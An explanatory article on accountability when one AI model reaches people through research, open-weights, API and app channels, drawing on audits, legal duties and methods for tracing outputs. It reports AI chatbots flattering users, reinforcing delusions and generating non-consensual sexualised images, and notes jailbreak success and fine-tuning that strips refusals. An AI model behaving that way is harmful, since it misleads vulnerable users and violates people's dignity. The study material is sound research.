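# Who is responsible for harmful output when one AI model is released through many channels

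## How does one AI model reach people through several channels?

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to produce a likely continuation of a text. Training sets these numbers, and it costs so much that developers, the organisations that train models, rarely do it for a single product. They train one base model and release it, or close variants of it, through several channels, four of which are common. In a research release, the developer gives the model to scientists or testers for study. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Through an API (application programming interface), another company's software sends requests to a model that the developer or a cloud company runs. In a consumer product, such as a chat app, members of the public type to the model directly.

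The same weights can therefore be used in a laboratory experiment, run on a hobbyist's laptop, or power a bank's help desk or a phone app. The organisations that could have prevented a harmful answer differ from case to case. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), a study of British regulation, advises policymakers to look at how a model is released, which can help them decide who should deal with which harms.

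### What stands between the model and the reader

If someone asked a base model how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day, it would just continue the text, drawing on any pharmacology, forum posts and fiction in its training data. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers questions usefully and declines some of them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects are present in every channel until someone fine-tunes the model again.

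The other layers are outside the model's weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user writes anything. A pharmacy's prompt, for example, might forbid the model to state a dose without mentioning the leaflet. Retrieval software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, and tools let the model run a search or a calculation. Either can improve or worsen an answer; retrieval might fetch the leaflet for the wrong strength of tablet. An input filter screens the question before the model receives it, and an output filter screens the answer before the reader sees it. The interface may add a warning, an age check or a button for reporting mistakes. Account rules and monitoring cover the whole service, through terms of use, logs and the power to suspend a customer.

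Several parties can write parts of a single system prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack in which the developer's instructions take precedence over those of the deployer (the organisation that puts the product in front of users), and the deployer's over the user's. Most parties see only what they wrote themselves. The team gave six commercial models information about the user's demographic group, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, and asked for descriptions of such groups. Across 50 groups, all six models produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap grew with model size. The experiment concerned stereotypes, and the effect may be different for medical errors. Still, it shows that a deployer can change a model's answers by moving a fact between the user's message and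 the system prompt, and the user would have no way to see why.

### Who controls each layer

Suppose that a company trains a model, M, and releases it in all four ways. Each version, when somebody asks about the painkiller, recommends twice the safe daily maximum. In the research release, a university team is testing M with volunteers, and one of them follows the advice. With the open weights, a small firm has fine-tuned M on medical text and posted the result on a hosting site, and a user has downloaded it. Through the API, a pharmacy chain has built an assistant for its customers. In the consumer app, a user asks the developer's own chatbot. The same words appear on four screens, and control over the layers behind them typically looks like this:

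| Layer | Research release | Open weights | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | Developer; researchers too, if they receive the weights | Developer, then anyone who downloads the model | Developer; deployer too, if the service allows it | Developer |
| System prompt | Researchers, within the developer's terms | Whoever runs the model | Deployer, beneath any developer instructions | Developer; users may add preferences |
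| Retrieval and tools | Researchers | Whoever runs the model | Deployer | Developer |
| Input and output filters | Developer or researchers, if anyone | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | Developer or cloud host, plus deployer | Developer |
| Interface | Developer or researchers | App builder or hosting service | Deployer | Developer |
| Account rules and monitoring | Developer, through access terms | Hosting service, if it runs the model; nobody on a private machine | Developer or cloud host for the deployer; deployer for its users | Developer |

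The last column is simple because a single company controls every layer. This makes the company easy to find, but it also means outsiders see little of what happens inside. The research column is the least settled because "research" describes a purpose and a set of terms more than a technique. One developer releases weights under a research licence, while another opens a test website to invited users, and they keep very different amounts of control.

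Releasing a model's weights openly spreads control over it more widely than any other channel does. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, held a workshop on the subject with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024. The resulting analysis, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, sorts 15 safeguards by who could apply them. To limit fake intimate imagery, for example, the developer can screen the training data, a downstream modifier (someone who fine-tunes another organisation's model) can add filters, a hosting service can remove models made for the purpose, and an app builder can detect such images and take reports from users. Anyone who runs the model on a private machine can avoid most of these safeguards, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals that the developer trained in. The list records what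 workshop participants agreed on, which is weaker evidence than a test of what works. It does show that a hosting service that runs a model for its visitors can monitor them much as an app builder can, even though the model is open.

The firm that fine-tunes M on medical text has real counterparts. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists Meditron, a version of Meta's open-weights model Llama fine-tuned for medicine. The guidance also lists Meta twice, as the developer of Llama 3 and as the operator of a chat website.

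### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about M can easily go wrong, because "responsible" has at least four meanings. One is that an organisation caused the harm. The political theorist Thompson (2017) sets out the usual test in *Designing Responsibility*, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test is easy to meet. In the pharmacy case, the developer, the pharmacy chain, any cloud company in between and the customer who took the tablets all meet it.

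To deserve blame, a party must also have been able to act otherwise, and ignorance excuses it only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor careless. For Thompson, it is enough that an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if the executive did not foresee the particular mistake. A pharmacy chain that deleted a warning to make its assistant sound friendlier would have difficulty avoiding blame by this standard.

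Liability, the legal duty to pay compensation, can exist without blame. As Thompson observes, the law can fine an organisation even if no one has settled whether organisations are moral agents.

A regulatory duty begins before any harm. A statute tells a named party to take precautions, and an authority can punish a lapse even if nobody comes to grief. Such duties work best when the party that bears them both knows the risks and can control them, and Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that AI supply chains pull the two apart. The firm that uses an AI system understands its own use best. The developer knows the model's failures, and commercial secrecy may keep that knowledge from travelling. Some risks arise only when several companies' components interact, so no one knows of them until the system is running. Reed and colleagues would keep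 the regulated firm as the main responsible party and add duties for the others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. (European Union law has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer".)

Who pays for harm depends mainly on four legal concepts. Negligence is causing foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care, and the injured person normally has to prove that failure. Under strict liability, a party owes compensation even if it was careful, but the injured person must still show that the party's product or activity caused the harm and, for products, usually that the product was defective. Joint and several liability lets the injured person recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. Recourse lets the party that paid recover part of the money from the others.

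An invented example shows why the last two matter. The pharmacy's customer loses €100,000, and a court assigns 30 per cent of the responsibility to the developer and 70 per cent to the pharmacy chain, which has gone bankrupt. If each party is liable only for its own share, the customer collects €30,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer collects the full sum from the developer, which then has a €70,000 recourse claim against a company with no money. The liability rule therefore determines whether the customer or the developer bears the risk of the bankruptcy.

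### The problem of many hands

Finding who is responsible among so many contributors was difficult before AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to a government decision, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual replies were hierarchical responsibility, under which the person at the top answers for everything below, and collective responsibility, under which the whole body answers together. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted willingly, and then to examine the official's excuses.

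In the later essay, Thompson rejects an excuse that closely fits AI releases, that someone else would have done it anyway. The developer of M could say that a rival's free model would have given the same dose, and the rival could say the same of M. If the excuse clears one of them, it clears everybody, and nobody is responsible for anything that two parties were ready to do. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of the other sufficient act. Thompson concedes that even after each person has received a fair share of the blame, the damage may be far larger than their combined faults. The proposed remedy is that an organisation should name people in advance to watch for structural defects and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they do not.

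Unlike a ministry, which has someone at the top, an AI supply chain consists of separate companies joined by contracts and flows of data. Cobbe, Veale and Singh point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that typically none of these companies controls the whole chain. A reviewer of their paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, noted that the problem of many hands had already prompted calls for strict liability for algorithmic systems. Strict liability is appealing because a claimant would not have to find out which party was careless.

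### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues add that each company in a supply chain has an "accountability horizon", a point beyond which it cannot see. It generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but may know nothing about companies further along the chain. Suppose the pharmacy chain bought its assistant from a software company, which rents M from a cloud company, which has a contract with the developer. The developer is now three steps from the pharmacy and may never have heard of it, and the pharmacy may know little about how the developer trained and tested M. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and in many such supply chains nobody has both.

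Cobbe and colleagues argue from the structure of cloud services and do not measure how far any actual firm can see. They also show that the companies partly create this horizon themselves. Sellers of AI services typically make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend, use standard contracts, and disclaim liability for what happens through the service. "Know your customer" checks, like those that banks carry out, would extend the horizon a little. This affects blame because, on Thompson's test, a developer has an excuse if it could not have learned of the pharmacy, but a much weaker one if it chose not to ask.

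Poor records make it harder to assign responsibility. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

Engineers inside these companies often take the same view. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged harms but nearly always said that dealing with them was someone else's job. One who worked on general-purpose methods compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. Another, who assembled translation demos from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the framework he had borrowed and said final responsibility lay with the client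 who deploys the service. Further down the supply chain, a technical lead selling virtual-reality software to defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

This does not show indifference, since the same interviews include a company that cancelled a contract over an unethical use and a team that let a project for tracking garment workers lapse through neglect. But the sample is small, and the interviews predate ChatGPT. Some developers have since become household names with a reputation to protect, so the study is better evidence of how the habit works than of how common it is now.

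### The chain as it stands in 2026

The best picture of the whole network comes from Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Their software searched the web month by month for deals and partnerships involving 36 large model developers, and a language model then extracted the relationships from more than 13,000 documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026. About 9,700 actors turned up. With rarely mentioned names and unclear relationships removed, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remain. (A pair of firms can account for many links, because the count starts afresh each month.)

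The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80 per cent of the ties, and about 85 per cent of the ties that concern models. So there are many chains, but most run through the same few firms. Part of this concentration comes from the method, which starts from big developers and counts what the press reports. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting firms by revenue would show even more concentration.

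The map shows 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 1,019 within two steps downstream of Google, counting only cases where one organisation supplies another with goods, services or access. Not all of them use the developer's model, since the second step may involve some other product. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so a client of IBM can depend on OpenAI without dealing with it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud. That puts ByteDance two steps from OpenAI, which is about as far as Cobbe and colleagues think a firm can see before it reaches its accountability horizon. By that estimate, OpenAI would not see a business that built on ByteDance's product.

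The links on the map seem mostly accurate. Of 50 that the team checked at random, 45 matched their sources in every field, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status. Omissions are the larger weakness. The documents are mainly in English, and the map leaves out private contracts, which an injured customer would often need to learn whose model had answered the question about the painkiller. Each link also reflects the date of its document and may since have lapsed.

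## How much do safeguards and behaviour differ between channels?

The layers around a model matter for responsibility only if they change what people receive. Researchers can check this by sending the same question through two channels at the same time and comparing the answers. Few did so until recently, because a program can send an API thousands of questions, while chat apps are designed for people typing by hand. Test results therefore come mostly from APIs, although most people use the apps.

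### The same questions by API and by app

The most careful comparison so far is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the web interface. The prompts came from nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics, and the others covered social bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and specialist knowledge. The researchers asked each question five times, always in a new chat, with memory switched off and web search switched off where possible. They sent the paired prompts within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to fall between them.

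Answers through the API were right more often than answers in the app, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). They were also more consistent, with two attempts at the same question both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent in the app. All seven systems did worse in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, and some individual results differed by much more. GPT 5.4 Thinking solved 94 per cent of a set of pronoun puzzles through the API and 75 per cent in the app.

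Pronoun puzzles rarely hurt anyone, so the results for bias and sycophancy matter more here. Each bias question tells a short story about people from different social groups and offers three answers, one of which is that there is not enough information. A model loses marks if it falls back on a stereotype. The sycophancy test uses 100 pairs of posts based on an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post of each pair the writer was in the right, and in the other the roles are reversed. A model fails the pair if it takes the writer's side both times. Higher scores are better in both tests:

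| System | Bias, API (%) | Bias, app (%) | Sycophancy, API (%) | Sycophancy, app (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 | 67.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 | 84.8 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 72.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 77.0 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 79.2 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 66.8 |
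| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 78.8 |
| Average | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.1 | 67.2 |

The gap between channels is small for bias but large for sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times in about 27 per cent of pairs through the API and 56 per cent in the app. GPT 5.3 Instant differed in the opposite direction on both tests, though its difference on sycophancy is small enough that it could be due to chance.

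An obvious explanation is the hidden system prompt that each company gives its app. Copies of these prompts circulate online, and Wang and colleagues added them to the API requests for five of the systems. Consistency fell almost to the level of the apps. The accuracy gap barely moved, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average.)

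The prompts did affect sycophancy, but not in a consistent direction. GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from 84.8 to 73.4, close to its app score. Gemini 3 Flash Fast fell to 55.9, well below its app score, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 88.0, further from its app score than before. The circulating prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still explain part of the gap. Changing how randomly the model picks its words made no significant difference in any of eight tests, and changing how long it reasons made a significant difference in only one of eight. Someone with only an API account cannot reliably reproduce the app's behaviour, and an API test is weak evidence of what the app's users receive.

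These comparisons are seriously limited because the companies do not generally reveal which checkpoint, or saved state of the weights, answers in the app. Wang and colleagues matched API and app by name and documentation, so some of the gap may come from different models rather than different safeguards. Not knowing the checkpoint also makes it harder to prove what caused a particular answer. All the accounts were paid, including business accounts for ChatGPT, and free users may see different behaviour. The scores measure benchmark errors, not injuries, and nobody can infer from them how often M, the invented model with the dangerous painkiller advice, would double the dose.

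The websites a model cites when it searches can also differ between channels. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 shopping questions written by real users to the ChatGPT and Gemini web apps. Their software sent the same question to the matching API a fraction of a second after capturing each answer. Of all the websites cited by either channel, an average of 12.0 per cent appeared in both for ChatGPT and 14.8 per cent for Gemini. Much of this difference is ordinary variation, because asking the same app twice produced an overlap of only 26.0 per cent for ChatGPT and 29.8 per cent for Gemini. The overlap between channels was lower still, so the channel seems to matter too, though the models behind the two channels may also have differed. Different sources are not necessarily worse, but the answer to the painkiller question could draw on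 a different leaflet.

### Conversations about delusions

Some harms build up over a long conversation, so a benchmark of single questions would miss them. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, 14 for each model in each channel. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into strange beliefs. In one opening message, the user has slept for two hours and thinks the lifts are stopping at whichever floor they think of. Others are about vaccine contracts or secret control of the weather.

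Research assistants copied the messages into the app by hand. Two people graded every reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user down, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They gave each instance one to three points, depending on its strength.

ChatGPT-4o averaged 12.7 negative points per reply through the API and 7.4 in the app. Most of the difference came from reinforcing delusions, which scored 6.6 through the API and 3.6 in the app. The app also referred the user to help 40 times as often, scoring 0.81 (standard error 0.37) against 0.02 through the API. It is fairly certain that the app did this more often, but the 40-fold figure is unreliable because the API version hardly ever did it and the app's score is imprecise.

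The app also started out better than the API version on delusions and escalation, but the two had converged by about the fifteenth turn. The app's referrals to help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined. This evidence suggests that whatever the app added helped least in the longest conversations.

With ChatGPT-5, the API scored better than the app, reversing the earlier pattern. The app scored 2.26 for negative behaviour and the API 1.95, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap in positive behaviour was wider, at 3.22 for the app and 5.05 for the API, but still uncertain with so few conversations. It is safer to conclude that the app's advantage had disappeared and that both versions behaved far better than ChatGPT-4o.

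The API version of ChatGPT-5 itself changed between August and October 2025. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results with August results from SpiralBench, an automated test by their co-author Sam Paech, for the same 14 opening messages. In August the model produced about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October that ratio had roughly reversed. Both tests used the same endpoint, the address where software sends its requests. According to OpenAI's documentation, this endpoint points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is using at the time, so the company can replace the model without changing the name. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over the two months, so a difference in testing methods is a less likely explanation.

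The experiment is small, and a simulated user may not behave like a person in distress. The two graders agreed only moderately. The team also reached the API through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers, and this may have affected the comparison. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using the service in a separate audit, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, after OpenRouter's results differed by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale from those of the providers' own APIs.

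### Why neither channel is always the safer

Scarso and colleagues asked models from four companies to rate the scientific credibility of a passage from 0 to 100. The passage starts from real evolutionary biology and ends with the unsupported claim that migration damages the "genetic interests" of ethnic groups. In February 2026, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rated it 75 through the API. On the web, the same model rated it 0 in 13 of 15 attempts and about 40 in the other two. Gemini 3 Pro rated it higher on the web, with an average of 35.7 compared with 15 through the API.

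Refusals did not consistently come from one channel either. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 declined to give a number in all 15 web attempts but gave the answer 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused through the API in 6 of 20 attempts in November and 3 of 20 in February. These results come from a single passage, and Grok's zeros look more like a malfunction than a judgement, since one reply gave 40 and then added a 0. But all the models handled two control statements correctly, so general ignorance of biology does not explain the differences.

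There is some evidence that apps are stricter than APIs about sensitive subjects, but the size of the effect is unclear because judges disagree widely. In *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues put 100 prompts about religion, politics, sex, hatred and crime to the web and API versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2025, and asked several judges to pick the more restricted answer in each pair. GPT-4o picked the web answer in 18 pairs for each product, and the API answer in 9 for Gemini and 13 for ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the web answer in 42 pairs for Gemini and 78 for ChatGPT. The human judges saw little difference, picking the web answer in 6 pairs for Gemini and 3 for ChatGPT, and the API answer in 4 and 1. A separate classifier rated Gemini's API answers as more restricted than its web answers.

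Another weakness of the design is that the team put a short instruction in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message for the web version. Neumann and colleagues had shown that moving text between those two places can change a model's answers.

A downloaded model can be more restricted than the same model accessed by API. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave evasive or otherwise softened answers at a 15.2 per cent higher relative rate when run locally than when accessed by API. Different versions of the weights could explain the difference.

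No channel is consistently safer, partly because the layers deal with different harms. A filter for sexual content does nothing about flattery, and a system prompt that makes a chatbot friendlier may well increase it. An app can therefore be stricter than the API on sensitive subjects and also more sycophantic.

Companies also change the channels separately. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings of the same passage on the web ranged from 10 to 92. By early November they had settled between 70 and 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8. Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of the change. OpenAI has introduced a system in ChatGPT that moves sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, but Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that it operates when a customer requests ChatGPT-4o through the API.

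An API is also meant to be built on, and the pharmacy chain's additions to M may make its answers safer or more dangerous than in any test of the API alone. A refusal is not always the safe answer either, because a customer who cannot find out the maximum dose may guess.

Memory could widen the gap further, but most of these audits switched it off or started with a fresh session. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues had 15 volunteers use their own accounts to give chatbots psychological questionnaires. The chatbots' answers were more hostile than those collected by API. The volunteers chose which models to use and the questionnaires were in Russian, so this is only weak evidence that a user's history matters.

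### Grok's images in January 2026

A company can also restrict one channel and leave another open, as happened with Grok's image tools. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X were asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok's account on X, which replies to users in public, posted many of these pictures. X and Grok's developer, xAI, belonged to the same group.

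On 9 January 2026, the reply bot began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. This limit applied to the public replies, and people without a subscription could still edit pictures in the Grok tab inside X, in the standalone Grok app and on Grok's website. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal.

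Within days, journalists at The Guardian used the standalone website to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos in which the women stripped to bikinis, and posted them on X. Later that month, Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with pictures of themselves and colleagues. The chatbot still produced sexualised images in most cases, even after the reporters told it that the person pictured did not consent, although the public account was producing far fewer.

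Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. None of these steps was a finding that either company had broken the law.

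The British case shows that the channel can affect how the law applies, as well as the safeguards. Ofcom said in early February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. It could, however, pursue X over similar images on the social network.

### The same weights at different hosts

Several hosting companies may sell API access to the same open weights under the same model name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists ways these services may differ: a host may compress the weights to save money, fine-tune them, rewrite prompts, add safety filters, or quietly send some requests to a related model. Several authors work for a team connected with the service that supplied the paper's data, but the list does not depend on that data.

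The differences are large enough to matter to a customer. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Overall quality varied by 4.8 points, and scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, varied by 9.5. Prices vary much more. Among the 15 hosts of the same model tracked by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the most expensive costs 10.5 times as much per task as the cheapest. The company also publishes an accuracy index for each host, which is useful because customers can't infer a host's accuracy from the model's name alone.

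Sometimes channels differ because of a simple mistake. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported that gpt-oss-120B had scored unusually low on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A Microsoft employee traced the low score to old serving software that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and used the medium setting for every request. Microsoft then fixed the problem. The model's developer had done nothing wrong, and a customer would have had little reason to suspect the host.

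Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found similar problems on a larger scale. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traced many user complaints to incorrect word-selection settings and began enforcing the right ones on its own API. It still found widespread differences between other hosts' results and its own. Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to its models, so it has a reason to stress their faults, but the independent measurements are consistent with its findings.

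A difference between hosts does not prove that one of them is worse. *DiFR* (2025) compared the outputs of several public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with those of a reference copy, and found that some hosts diverged much more than others. Heavy compression could cause this, but so could harmless choices, such as a different template for marking where each message begins and ends.

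Almost all the evidence on differences between channels concerns quality, and far less is known about harm. The closest evidence comes from *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which compared inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate its answers. It tested them with JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. With identical weights, the share of attacks that succeeded against a small DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently on every engine.

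The test compared programs rather than companies, so it does not show which hosts are less safe. But it means a host can weaken some models' refusals just by choosing different software, without fine-tuning the models or removing a filter. OpenAI warns users of its open weights that they must add their own safeguards.

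## Can a harmful output be traced to a model, a version and a cause?

A customer who took too many painkillers on M's advice probably has only a screenshot showing the answer and the product's name. That is not enough to identify the weights that produced the answer, because apps, APIs and hosts can give different answers under the same model name. An investigator has to establish which model, version and channel the answer came from, and sometimes which account, and then which layer caused the harm. Outsiders have fairly good methods for tracing an answer's origin but almost none for finding its cause.

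### Logs and version names

The best evidence of where an output came from is the log kept by whoever ran the model. When the pharmacy chain's assistant sends a question to M, the developer or cloud host can record the time, the account, the checkpoint, the full input and the answer. Anyone with access to that log can identify the model, version, channel and account. But the injured customer has to get the log from a company that may have to pay damages, and has to trust that it is complete. If M ran on a private machine, there may be no log.

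A log that contains only a model name may not identify the version that produced an output. Among the API names that Wang and colleagues tested, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 includes the date of a particular release, while gpt-5.3-chat-latest appears to mean whichever version is newest. Companies may also send different accounts or requests to different variants of a model without telling anyone, a practice known as undisclosed routing, so two customers who ask the same question at the same time may get answers from different variants.

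### Marks in the output

A watermark is a hidden pattern that stays in the output, so an outsider can check for it without the company's log. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the software nudges the model towards the favoured half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words.

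Suppose that ordinary text contains 50 per cent favoured words and watermarked text 75 per cent. An ordinary 200-word answer would almost never contain 150 favoured words by chance, but about one in 50 ordinary 20-word answers would contain 15 or more, and advice about a dose can be that short. Paraphrasing also weakens the evidence because it replaces the words that the detector counts. Anyone who runs open weights can leave out the watermarking software. Some developers try to train the pattern into the weights instead, but Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that fine-tuning often destroys a base model's watermark.

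Content credentials are signed notes attached to files, recording how the files were made. If anyone alters a note, its signature no longer matches. But notes are easy to remove, and copying text out of a chat window doesn't copy the note, so credentials suit pictures much better than conversations. OpenAI uses them together with SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, and has extended its marking to audio. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to cover text later.

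Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires such marks. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Yicai.

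The duty differs between channels because it applies to AI systems and not to bare models. The full guidelines from the European Commission (2026) encourage developers to build marking into their models but do not oblige them to. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the article covers companies whose applications use somebody else's model. For M, this means:

- In the consumer app, the developer must mark the answers.
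- Through the API, the duty probably falls on the pharmacy chain, if it offers the assistant under its own name.
- A developer that publishes only the weights has no marking duty, but someone who releases a complete open-source system does.
- A system built and used solely for scientific research is exempt, along with its outputs. The exemption ends if anyone also puts the system to another use.

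Even a perfect mark may reveal less than an investigator needs. About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice on how companies can comply by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The code requires signatories to record whether content is AI-generated, but adding more detail about its origin is optional, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. Signatories must also give the public a free way to check whether their own system made something. A positive result therefore identifies the company, but not necessarily the version or the account. For now, people must try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to set up a way to direct them to the right one.

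The code also includes two optional methods, logging outputs and storing "fingerprints" of them for later comparison. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, explains that logging suits text and fingerprinting suits sound and images, and that neither is enough to comply. Logging is therefore the most informative method for a chatbot's medical advice, but it is optional.

### Fingerprinting a model

An investigator can also fingerprint the model by sending it a chosen set of questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. This requires access to the service but not the operator's cooperation.

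*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a fingerprint check to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often where the official API is unavailable. Of 24 endpoints at three such services, 11 failed the check and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent correctly through Google's own API but only about 37 per cent through the shadow APIs. A patient harmed by a similar wrong answer might well blame Google, even though the answer came through a shadow API.

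Zhang and colleagues treat an endpoint as a likely substitution only if its fingerprint matches some other model, because a low score alone could come from a badly run service. Even a match is not proof, and a service that passes the test may switch models later. Identifying the service may not help the victim much, because 15 of the 17 shadow APIs in their study were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

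### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Fingerprinting asks which known model an endpoint resembles. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether an endpoint's answers could have come from one particular model. Their test needs only text:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, and collects about ten continuations of each from the API. The auditor then collects the same number from a reference copy of the model, using the same settings.
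2. For every two continuations of the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same character.
3. The auditor averages these counts for pairs within the reference sample, for pairs within the API sample, and for pairs with one text from each. The distance between the samples is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
4. The auditor shuffles the texts between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time, which shows how large it can get by luck.
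5. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the API is not serving the reference model unaltered.

Suppose that texts from the same source match at 30 positions on average and texts from different sources at 26. The distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 26) = 8. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach a distance of 8, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

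With ten continuations per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4 per cent across alterations such as compression and watermarking. Among 13 models, it detected about three-quarters of complete swaps within the Llama family and all other complete swaps. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024, but that result is too old to reveal much about the same hosts today.

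A more basic weakness is that the test can mistake an honest host's randomness setting, repetition penalty or default system prompt for a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such choices. The method runs each answer through a copy of the claimed model and measures how improbable the words are under that model. Honest settings tend to shift the whole batch of answers, so the method first adjusts for a general shift and then counts the answers that still look very odd.

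On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate of TokenRhythm's method never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The company then simulated hosts that secretly sent 10 per cent of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the method caught at least 69 per cent of these hosts in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao's test, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variations, caught none in the settings where the company compared the two. TokenRhythm was testing its own method against a rival's, but the result shows how much a test's power depends on which variations the auditor counts as honest.

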